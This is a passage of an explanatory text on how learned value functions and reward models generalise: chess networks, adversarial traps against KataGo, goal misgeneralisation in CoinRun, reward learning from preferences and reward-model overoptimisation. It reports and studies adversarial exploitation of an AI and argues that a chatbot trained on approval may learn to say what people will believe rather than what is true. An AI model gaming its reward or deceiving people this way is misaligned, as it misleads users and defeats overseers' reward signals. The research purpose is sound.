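Even the largest network played well below the level of Stockfish, the engine that labeled its training data. In a tournament between programs, the network had an Elo rating of 2299, compared with 2711 for Stockfish at the setting that produced the labels. By the Elo formula, Stockfish would score about 91% against the network. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger network or more data would close the gap.

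Some of the failures have nothing to do with the amount of data:

- A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network sees only the current board. No number of examples could teach it to notice a repetition.
- The labels give every forced checkmate a value of 100%, whether it takes three moves or ten. In a winning position the network may therefore switch between plans, and it sometimes lets the win slip.

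Ruoss and colleagues patched both problems with extra rules. The remaining weakness was tactical. Chess masters who reviewed the network's games found that it usually lost to other programs because of a single blunder. In one game, the network favoured a rook sacrifice and rated its own position as better, then reversed that evaluation on the next move.

The most extreme errors are on illegal moves. The notation has 1,968 possible moves, of which about 30 are legal in a typical position. Ruoss and colleagues normally have the value network evaluate only the legal ones. When they had it evaluate all 1,968, the move it rated highest was legal in 0.5% of test positions and in none of 1,000 opening positions, which is worse than picking at random. Stockfish had supplied no values for illegal moves, so training never corrected the network's predictions for them, and the highest prediction was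 almost always for one of them. A network that they trained to predict Stockfish's best move chose a legal one 99.5% of the time. Ruoss and colleagues don't count the value network's failure as a defect, because a chess program can always list the legal moves. But it shows that training on billions of labels for one set of actions may not improve predictions for actions outside it.

### Three queens and fifteen knights

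In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) used the same collection of positions to test how a chess network handles unfamiliar boards. Their 270-million-parameter network predicts Stockfish's best move directly, so it is a policy, not a value function. Before training, they removed the 0.43% of positions that can arise only after a pawn has reached the far side and become another piece, such as boards with three white queens. They then tested the network on those positions and on stranger ones, without giving it a list of legal moves.

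| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56% |
| More pieces of one type than a player starts with | 97% | 30% |
| Starting positions with the back row shuffled | 96% | 23% |
| Artificial boards with 3 to 15 white knights and several rooks | 90% | 2% |

The network still followed the rules for moving pieces on boards unlike any in its training data, but it chose much worse moves. The last column exaggerates the decline, because an opening position has many good moves and the network may pick a different one from Stockfish's. Whole games are a fairer test. In a tournament with five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the back row.

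But on Lichess, its rating was about the same in both games, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, so shuffling the pieces hurts them too, while Stockfish searches for a good move in either game. The measured weakness therefore depends partly on the opponents. In the earlier work by Ruoss and colleagues, a 9-million-parameter value network played Chess960 only against other programs, and its rating dropped from 2054 to 1539.

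### How to trap a superhuman program

In these chess tests the researchers chose the unfamiliar positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead trained an opponent to find such positions against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's network learned to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning by playing against itself. A search then explores possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, and a few hundred visits per move are enough for KataGo to play better than any human.

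Wang and colleagues trained adversary programs in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversaries could look up which moves KataGo's network would suggest, but they had no access to its weights. The first adversary won nearly every game against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. KataGo's network estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99.5% in these positions, but KataGo won 1.2% of the games. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this attack.

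Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against KataGo with the rule in place. It found a trap that works like this:

1. The adversary builds a small group in one part of the board, which looks dead by normal standards.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. Over a hundred moves or more, the adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside.
4. The adversary fills the ring's last liberties and captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

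For most of such a game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. In a game that Wang and colleagues analysed in detail, until move 189 KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found.

The adversary loses to amateurs and ranked as a novice on a public server, but people can copy its trap. A strong player on the research team used it to win 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo program on that server. He also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, normally a hopeless handicap.

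### Why self-play leaves the error in place

Rings of this kind are rare in ordinary Go, so KataGo had few examples to learn from. Self-play is probably also part of the reason, because both sides use the same network. If that network rates a ring as safe, the opponent has no reason to spend a hundred moves surrounding it. The ring survives, its owner wins, and the result agrees with the network's prediction.

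The acting agent in the Hopper experiments corrected its overestimates by trying the actions it overrated. In Go, the opponent has to expose the error by exploiting it, and an opponent that misjudges the same positions won't do so. KataGo's estimate could even be roughly right for games between copies of KataGo, though it is badly wrong for games against somebody who knows how to capture the ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues also consider self-play a likely cause in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), because playing only against itself may discourage a program from exploring.

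### What search repairs

More search makes the trap less effective, but slowly. Wang and colleagues played the same adversary against KataGo at several settings:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo needs over an hour per move on good home hardware.

Search plays out possible moves and uses the value network to evaluate the resulting positions. If the capture happens within those moves, the network evaluates a board where the ring is already gone, which is easy. If the capture comes later, the network has to evaluate the ring itself, and its error affects the search result.

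To test this more directly, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and returned to the last position in each where it could still have won. With 50,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in five of the ten positions, and with 500,000 visits, it found one in eight of them. But the adversary can learn to set longer traps. Against KataGo with 1,600 visits, the fastest capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. For a later adversary playing against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

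### Training on the trap

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings. Within months the original adversary could hardly win. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

Tseng and colleagues tested whether stronger defences would work. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on rings for longer and on more kinds of ring. They also ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. Finally, they trained a professional-level Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a *convolutional* network like KataGo's. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, and KataGo's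 developer had suggested that this might make large rings hard to judge. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly.

| Defence | Games a new adversary won at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Self-play from positions with rings, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer, with no training on rings | 78% |

Every one of these adversaries won by capturing rings. At 512 visits, the vision transformer lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never played against it. So convolution isn't the cause of the weakness, although the transformer was a weaker player than KataGo and a much deeper transformer might do better.

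Training on rings did make KataGo harder to beat. After nine rounds, it beat all the earlier adversaries nearly every time. Another new adversary won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and further training didn't help. One adversary also used a method that needs no ring. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking one back. This method won 91% of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 version of KataGo.

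### Missing examples or a missing concept?

One explanation is that KataGo had trained on too few rings, and that enough of them would fix the problem. The other is that KataGo never learned in general what makes a group alive, only rules that work for the groups that usually come up in its games.

The success against old adversaries supports the first explanation. A tiny share of extra training games was enough to stop a fixed attack, so the network can evaluate at least those rings correctly. The early-passing trick also supports it, because the adversary's own network, which had trained on many such games, predicted their final scores very accurately, while KataGo's predictions were wildly wrong. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely.

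But a shortage of rings alone does not easily explain the later adversaries' success. The new rings differed from the old ones in size, position and the shape of the small group inside. These differences hardly matter to a human player, who can defend about equally easily in every case. If KataGo had learned the general idea from the earlier rings, it should have handled the new ones.

Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence using pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones. The change broke the ring but did not affect the best move or the fate of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions completely differently. These networks' evaluations therefore depend on whether the stones form a ring, which should have been irrelevant here.

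David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that the network may count a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring of stones, the information can travel all the way round, and the network has no way to detect that it has returned to its starting point, so it counts the same liberties again. It might then treat a ring with three liberties as though it had six or nine. This is only a hypothesis, and KataGo already receives some liberty counts from a hand-written program, so miscounting may not be the full explanation.

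If Wu is right, the two explanations are connected. Passing counts from stone to stone gives the same answer as counting each liberty once for any group without a loop. Nearly all of KataGo's training positions therefore fit both rules, just as the learner driver's lessons fitted both "go on green" and "go when the car in front goes". Adding more ordinary games would not distinguish the two rules. Adding games with loops would, but the network can also fit those games by learning exceptions for the loops it has seen, and the repeated success of new adversaries suggests that it mostly did so.

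Go programs have a similar difficulty with *ladders*, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board. The moves are almost all forced, but the result depends on stones at the far side. Networks misjudge ladders even with thousands of visits per move. KataGo's developers solved this by writing a separate program that works out ladders and gives the network the answer. This fix only works for weaknesses the developers know about, and nobody knew that an opponent could exploit rings so reliably until the adversary did it.

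Finding enough attacks also takes a lot of computing power. In the nine rounds that Tseng and colleagues ran, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them. A novice can learn to defend against the whole family of attacks from a short explanation.

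## When several goals fit the same training data

KataGo may have misjudged rings because two ways of counting liberties gave the same answer in nearly all its training positions. Goals can also coincide during training. If an agent always finds a coin at the right-hand end of a level and gets a reward of 10 for touching it, it could learn to value the coin, the end of the level, or a mixture of the two.

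Suppose that a value function adds a when the agent is at a coin and b when it is at the end of the level:

| | At a coin? | At the end? | Reward | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes | Yes | 10 | a + b |
| Training | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Test | Yes | No | 10 | a |
| Test | No | Yes | 0 | b |

The predictions match the training rewards perfectly whenever a + b = 10. The solution a = 10 and b = 0 is also right in the test, but a = 0 and b = 10 gets both test rows wrong. Both have zero training error, so we can't tell from the training error which one the network has learned, a problem called *underdetermination*. A million more levels of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would only repeat the first two rows.

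Training still produces a particular a and b, which depend on how the network represents its input. In a linear function whose weights start at zero, gradient descent arrives at a = b = 5 if both features are equally strong signals. If the signal for the end of the level is three times as strong, its weight changes three times as fast, and each change has three times the effect on the prediction. So b grows nine times as fast as a, and training ends at a = 1 and b = 9. The function then gives an empty end of the level a much higher value than a coin elsewhere, although the rewards don't favour the end over the coin.

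In this small model, one training example from either test row would determine which goal is learned, if training continued until the error was exactly zero. Real training stops before then, so it matters how common such examples are.

### Coins, cheese and keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the coin experiment and three others on modified ProcGen games. They used PPO, an algorithm that trains a policy network, or *actor*, with the help of a critic.

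In the game CoinRun, the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have had a slight influence. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

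In the first maze test, an agent playing a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. The researchers then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large, even though the corner no longer perfectly predicted reward.

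The second maze test had no favoured location. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs. Whether this counts as a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted lines or yellow things, and the training rewards are consistent with both.

In the last game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures, in the corner of the screen, of the keys it had already collected.

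Langosco and colleagues distinguish such behaviour from plain incompetence by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, that the agent is heading for some goal or that it is following a rule that need not serve any goal. They call the failure goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little reward and the first explanation makes its path more probable. They could calculate this in a small grid world, where the probability of being goal-directed was above 99.9% for an agent that walked to the goal's old position and about 7% for one that got lost from a new starting point. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, so in CoinRun they diagnose the failure by watching what the agent does.

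*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the agent must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. In one of the paper's games, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple and −1 each time a monster catches it. Shields give no reward, but each one destroys the next monster that touches the agent. The agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples.

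The training rewards distinguished apples from shields, since only apples earned reward. But an agent that always preferred shields would also have done well in the short episodes. The agent's success also created the unfamiliar situation, because a less skilled agent would not have run out of monsters. Training on 100-step episodes, which included times without monsters, fixed the problem.

### The critic and the actor learn different things

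Langosco and colleagues also compared the value estimates that the CoinRun agent's critic gave to 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

Part of this may be correct, because a policy that runs past coins will earn little from a coin in the middle of a level. But a high value for the end of a level is wrong when there is no coin there.

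The researchers then made the end wall passable. The actor walked through the wall all 114 times it reached it, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. An agent following the critic should have stopped there or come back. The actor had learned something like "go right", and the critic something like "be at the wall". No training level had anything beyond the wall, so the two rules had never conflicted.

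PPO uses the critic only during training, to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. At test time the actor chooses actions alone, so we can't infer such an agent's goal from the critic's value function, even when both were learned in the same training run. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values.

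### How many exceptions are enough?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) addresses why 2% of levels made such a difference in CoinRun and whether that share would be enough elsewhere. It divides levels into two kinds. In most training levels, pursuing the wrong goal is also the best way to achieve the right one. In the remaining share, α, the two goals require different behaviour.

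Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses nothing in the ordinary levels and at most 1 in each exception, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training may therefore stop at this agent. The researchers prove that this outcome is possible, but how likely it is depends on the network and the algorithm.

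They measured how often the exceptions had to occur in three small grid games:

| Game | What coincided in training | Share of exceptions ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese and top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collecting keys and opening chests | About 10% |

The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore no general rule.

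Their remedy is to train more on levels where the agent has high *regret*, which is the best achievable return minus the return the agent gets. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner, and an agent that goes straight to it gets the best achievable return of 0.9. An agent that ignores the cheese has a regret of 0.9. If such levels make up 1% of training, they add only 0.009 to the agent's average regret. A second program, the adversary, searches for high-regret levels and makes the agent train on them far more often.

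Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works in the ideal case. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its return is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the levels. In practice, success depended on the adversary. The strongest version could edit levels and had access to the exact regret, because a separate program solved every level. Training with it prevented goal misgeneralisation in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was an exception.

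Usually nobody knows the best achievable return, so a more realistic version used the highest return the agent had reached in each level instead. In Keys and Chests, this version did worse than ordinary training. In levels with few chests, agents rarely opened many of them by luck, so the estimated regret was too low and the adversary picked the wrong levels. When the initial levels included no exceptions, the method worked only if the adversary's edits could create some.

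The method also does not help if the reward favours the wrong goal in the exceptional levels it finds.

### Which feature wins?

When the rewards don't distinguish between two features, it would be useful to predict which one an agent will pursue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with 108 agents in simple mazes. Each agent learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, and most then learned to reach a second. They then put every agent in mazes with two objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen, and counted how often it reached each one first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes for each pair.

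The agents chose between objects fairly consistently, even though training had never required a choice between two objects. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. For 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the gem and the line. But the earlier experiment used just one pair of objects, and Brown and Young found that individual features differed greatly in their influence, with crosses having the most and black the least. A general rule that shape matters more than colour may therefore not hold for a particular pair.

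Earlier goals also left traces. Brown and Young model this by giving each feature a value and adding up the values of an object's features. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until they reach a fixed total, and features that stand out more to the network get a larger part of the increase. If all features stand out equally and the total is 10, the model gives:

| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
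|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Red ring only | 5 | 0 | 5 |

When the second stage begins, a red ring already has a value of 5 because it is red, so only another 5 has to be divided between red and ring. If offered a blue cross and a blue ring, this agent would tend to choose the cross, although its most recent training rewarded a ring. In the real agents too, old features kept some of their value, while repeated features gained more and held back the learning of new ones.

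The full model also allows for features that the network partly confuses. It uses a single set of 57 fitted numbers to describe 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting object present. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. But a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

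These preferences describe the agents' behaviour, not their critics' value estimates. All the agents used PPO and the same type of network, and Brown and Young leave open whether agents that choose actions from learned Q-values would behave the same way.

### Means mistaken for ends

The rewards in all these experiments were correct. A reward learned from people's judgements can be systematically wrong, because people often judge a situation by what it will lead to. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that confusing these two motives in a learned reward can lead to very bad results.

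Their example has three states, which we can call waiting, the chore and the prize. An agent that tries to leave the waiting state has a small chance, here 1 in 15, of reaching the chore, where the reward is −1. From there it can move on to the prize, where the reward is 20, and then it has to wait again. It can also stay at the chore indefinitely, with a reward of −1 per step.

The best policy is to keep going round. A round takes 17 steps on average, 15 of them waiting, and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.12 per step. Staying at the chore earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

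Now consider the value of each state under the best policy. As there is no discounting, Marklund and colleagues measure it as the sum of future rewards in excess of the average. If waiting has a value of 0, then

V(prize) = 20 − 1.12 + 0 = 18.88

V(chore) = −1 − 1.12 + 18.88 = 16.76

The chore has a high value because the prize comes next. Suppose the learned reward is mostly the true reward, with a little of this value mixed in:

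| Learned reward | At the chore | At the prize | Average per step for going round | Average per step for staying at the chore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward only | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | −1 |
| 90% reward, 10% value | 0.78 | 19.89 | 1.22 | 0.78 |
| 80% reward, 20% value | 2.55 | 19.78 | 1.31 | 2.55 |
| Value only | 16.76 | 18.88 | 2.10 | 16.76 |

When the share of value is 20%, an agent that maximises the learned reward stays at the chore forever, which is the worst possible result by the true reward. The agent starts doing this at a share of about 13%. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share, however small, can cause this if the prize is large enough and the chance to leave the waiting state is low enough. By the formulas in their extended 2025 version, a share of 1% is enough if the prize is worth more than 90,000 and the chance is below 1 in 300.

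Even the learned reward is much larger for the prize than for the chore, but the agent can collect the prize only once per round, while it can collect the chore's small reward at every step. According to Marklund and colleagues, the danger is greatest when the best states are hard to revisit and a merely promising state is easy to stay in.

They also show how value can get into a learned reward. A common method asks people to compare two short clips of behaviour. Suppose people judge a clip by the rewards in it, R, plus the value V of the state where it ends. The probability that they choose the first clip is then

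σ(R₁ + V₁ − R₂ − V₂),

where the logistic function σ turns a difference into a probability. The usual method of fitting a reward assumes σ(R₁ − R₂) instead. If both clips show a single step from the same state, R₁ and R₂ are equal and cancel out, so the choices depend only on V. With unlimited comparisons linking all the states, the fitted "reward" is exactly the value function, apart from a constant. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value.

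The theorems apply to this one small example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards to mix reward and value less neatly. Their best real illustration is a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key. The reward learned from human feedback was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the trained agent stayed at the top rung instead of fetching the key. This fits the theory, but it is a single observation.

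One possible remedy is to fit a better model of how people choose. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe a method that uses the first formula to learn R and V together from the same choices. Comparisons of single steps from the same state can't separate R from V, because the reward cancels out, so the method needs more varied clips.

Another option is to reward each action by its *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much worse the action is than the best one. In the example, staying at the chore has an advantage of −2.12, while each step of the best policy has an advantage of 0, so the agent keeps going round. Marklund and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the exact advantage preserves the best policy. But in that work's experiments, agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

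### Truth or approval?

The January 2026 LessWrong essay about a hypothetical chatbot with a separate critic applies similar reasoning to honesty. The chatbot's critic learns to predict human approval, and its actor searches for answers that the critic scores highly. Unlike in PPO, the critic would directly steer the chatbot's behaviour.

Suppose people reward answers they believe to be true. The chatbot's model of the world contains beliefs about the facts, and also beliefs about what the person thinks. The critic could compare an answer with either. The two comparisons seem about equally complex, but they don't predict reward equally well:

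| Answer | Person's reward | Score if the critic tracks truth | Score if the critic tracks the person's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and the person believes it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False, and the person rejects it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True, but the person rejects it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| False, but the person believes it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If people judge 950 out of 1,000 answers correctly, a critic that scores answers by whether they are true will mispredict 50 of those judgements, while one that scores them by whether people will believe them will mispredict none. The essay concludes that training would favour the second critic, and that the chatbot would learn to tell people what they will think is true.

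This differs from CoinRun, where both goals fitted the training data equally well and a few exceptions favoured the intended one. In the chatbot's case, the exceptions favour the wrong goal, so more feedback from the same people makes the problem worse. Feedback with fewer mistakes would help, for example from people who use other AI systems to check answers. According to the essay, this would probably not be enough, because a smarter system could predict the remaining mistakes too.

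All of this is argument. The essay reports no experiment and advises readers to take its analysis of honesty with a grain of salt.

One possible reply relies on *natural abstractions*, the hypothesis that different learning systems form roughly the same high-level concepts, such as "tree". If honesty is such a concept, the chatbot may not need to learn it from feedback. One reader cautioned that a critic models the reward signal rather than the world, so the system could have a clear concept of honesty while its critic scored something else. Another reader answered that the critic builds on the model's concepts, which makes it more likely to use them, though it doesn't have to.

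A second reply is that language models first learn to predict large amounts of human writing, which gives them human concepts and ways of reasoning before they receive any reward. According to the essay, this is probably an important reason why current models mostly behave well, but it is unclear how long the effect will last as developers add more reinforcement learning.

### Stopping early or fitting the reward too closely

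Stopping training sooner might keep a critic from fitting the reward so closely that it learns people's mistakes along with their intentions. Steven Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) examines this idea for a hypothetical brain-like AI with a learned value function. If updates continue indefinitely, the system's desires match the reward function ever more closely, including its errors, which the system then exploits. If updates stop too early, the desires may reflect whatever happened to come first in training, and it is unclear how they apply to situations training never covered. Byrnes equates this second problem with goal misgeneralisation.

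Early stopping would help here, as it often does in ordinary regression, if the intended goal were the simple pattern and the reward's errors were the noise. Byrnes attributes a view like this to the researcher John Wentworth, who has suggested that a model of human values could be simpler than a model of exactly how people gave their feedback.

Byrnes is sceptical. He compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading". Both require a model of what the other person believes, so "don't be misleading" isn't obviously simpler. He expects a system to learn "don't get caught" first, because it is more directly connected to something visible, the other person's annoyance. In that case, stopping training early would preserve the wrong goal.

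Byrnes therefore looks at ways to stop only certain updates. He suggests that human compassion may work this way. On his account, the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings when they are physically present, and it doesn't unlearn this when they are absent. So people still care about someone far away, even if hurting that person would have no consequences for themselves. This is a hypothesis about the brain, and Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to build an AI that works this way.

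One reader objected that morality comes less from such instincts than from culture, which language models absorb from text. The reader thought current models already reason well about somewhat unfamiliar moral questions. Byrnes replied that today's models are basically fine, mainly because they imitate human data, but he expects imitation to matter less in future systems.

Brown and Young measured the dependence on early training that worries Byrnes, and found that the order of training had a real but small effect in their mazes. The contrast between their results and those of the gem experiment also supports Byrnes's doubt that the intended goal will be the simpler one, since even with coloured shapes in a maze it is hard to predict which feature a network will learn more easily. None of these experiments tested whether a critic trained on human approval learns to track truth or belief.

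## Reward models fitted to preferences

The chatbot with a separate critic is hypothetical, but developers do train networks to predict human approval. In the most common method, people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the chosen answer a higher score. A language model then learns to write answers that score highly.

### From choices to scores

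The method assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, which is the σ(R₁ − R₂) of the previous section applied to whole answers. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person chooses A is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The loss for one comparison is −log of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, so the model predicts that people choose A 73% of the time. If the person chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31, and training raises r(A) and lowers r(B), with a gradient of magnitude 0.27 on each score. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the scores the other way, with a gradient of magnitude 0.73 on each. When people choose A 73% of the time, these gradients cancel on average and the difference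 between the scores stays at 1.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that this loss constrains only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the loss. If people only compare answers to the same prompt, the data don't determine how an answer to one prompt should score relative to an answer to another.

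Fitting a reward model to preferences is ordinary supervised learning. The input is a pair of answers, the target is a recorded choice, and the loss is the same as in logistic regression. The targets don't contain the network's own predictions or change as it learns, so bootstrapping can't explain why a reward model fails when something later maximises its output. That later maximisation is the only one of the possible differences between value learning and function fitting that applies here.

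### The best of 147 answers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what this maximising does. Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs. They then used a language model to search for answers that a smaller model scored highly.

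It did so in one of two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning (RL), the scores change the language model's weights. Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved the policy by its *KL divergence* from the original one. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely they have become. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true score relative to the starting point followed

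best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives:

| d | KL divergence | Answers sampled (n) | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | About 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | About 147 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | About 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | About 24 million | 0 |

The true score peaks at 147 samples. Further search makes the answers worse while the learned score keeps rising, which is called *overoptimisation*. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The last row of the table is well beyond the range they tested.

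Under RL the true score falls more slowly as d grows, but the two curves are hard to compare. RL changes a policy in many ways that don't affect reward, so it takes far more KL divergence to reach the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted the true score against the learned score, the methods looked much more alike.

Random errors alone would not produce this fall. Suppose the score is the sum of quality and error, which are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 4 above average is then, on average, 2 better than average. Picking the highest-scoring answers favors those with positive errors, so the policy improves by less than its scores suggest, but it still improves. For the true score to fall, the relation between score and quality has to change as the answers become more unusual. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer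 answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the search then finds answers that are far too long.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so true scores fell later. More comparisons helped too, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. The language model's size made little difference. One with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

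These experiments used GPT-3 models. Later work has found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. An answer's implied score is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed its probability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods also overoptimise, and that the RL formula fits their results with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

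### How much search the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. The best a policy can do is therefore to pick the best of those 2M, and the maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. A limit K on the KL divergence restricts the policy in a similar way. Together, the two limits give

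gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

More search can't help once K exceeds log M, so K should grow like log M. For best-of-n, K is roughly log n − 1, so the number of samples n should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons M. The gain grows much more slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

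To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its choices. For each amount of data M, they recorded the highest true score at any n up to 8,192. These peaks followed √(log M) closely, and much better than √M or M, though log M fitted almost as well for the smallest model. The pattern held even when they added noise that changed a third of the labels.

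The test prompts were not in the training data, so these reward models must have generalised to answers they had never seen, which is impossible in the theory. The experiment so far supports the formula more strongly than it supports the explanation. It also used a reward model in place of people, and selected among sampled answers without training a policy.

### Small average error, large regret

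A reward model can rank almost all held-out pairs correctly and still lead to a very bad policy. Suppose that the true quality of answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model scores every answer correctly except for one worthless kind, which it scores at 10. The original policy writes this kind once in 10,000 answers. On that policy's answers, the reward model's average error is 0.001, and it ranks at least 99.98% of random pairs correctly. But a policy that fully maximises the score writes only the worthless kind, so its quality is 0 and its regret, the shortfall from the best possible policy, is 1.

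Best-of-n shows how this happens gradually:

| Answers sampled | Chance that a worthless one is among them | Average quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.91 |
| 147 | 1.5% | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.37 |

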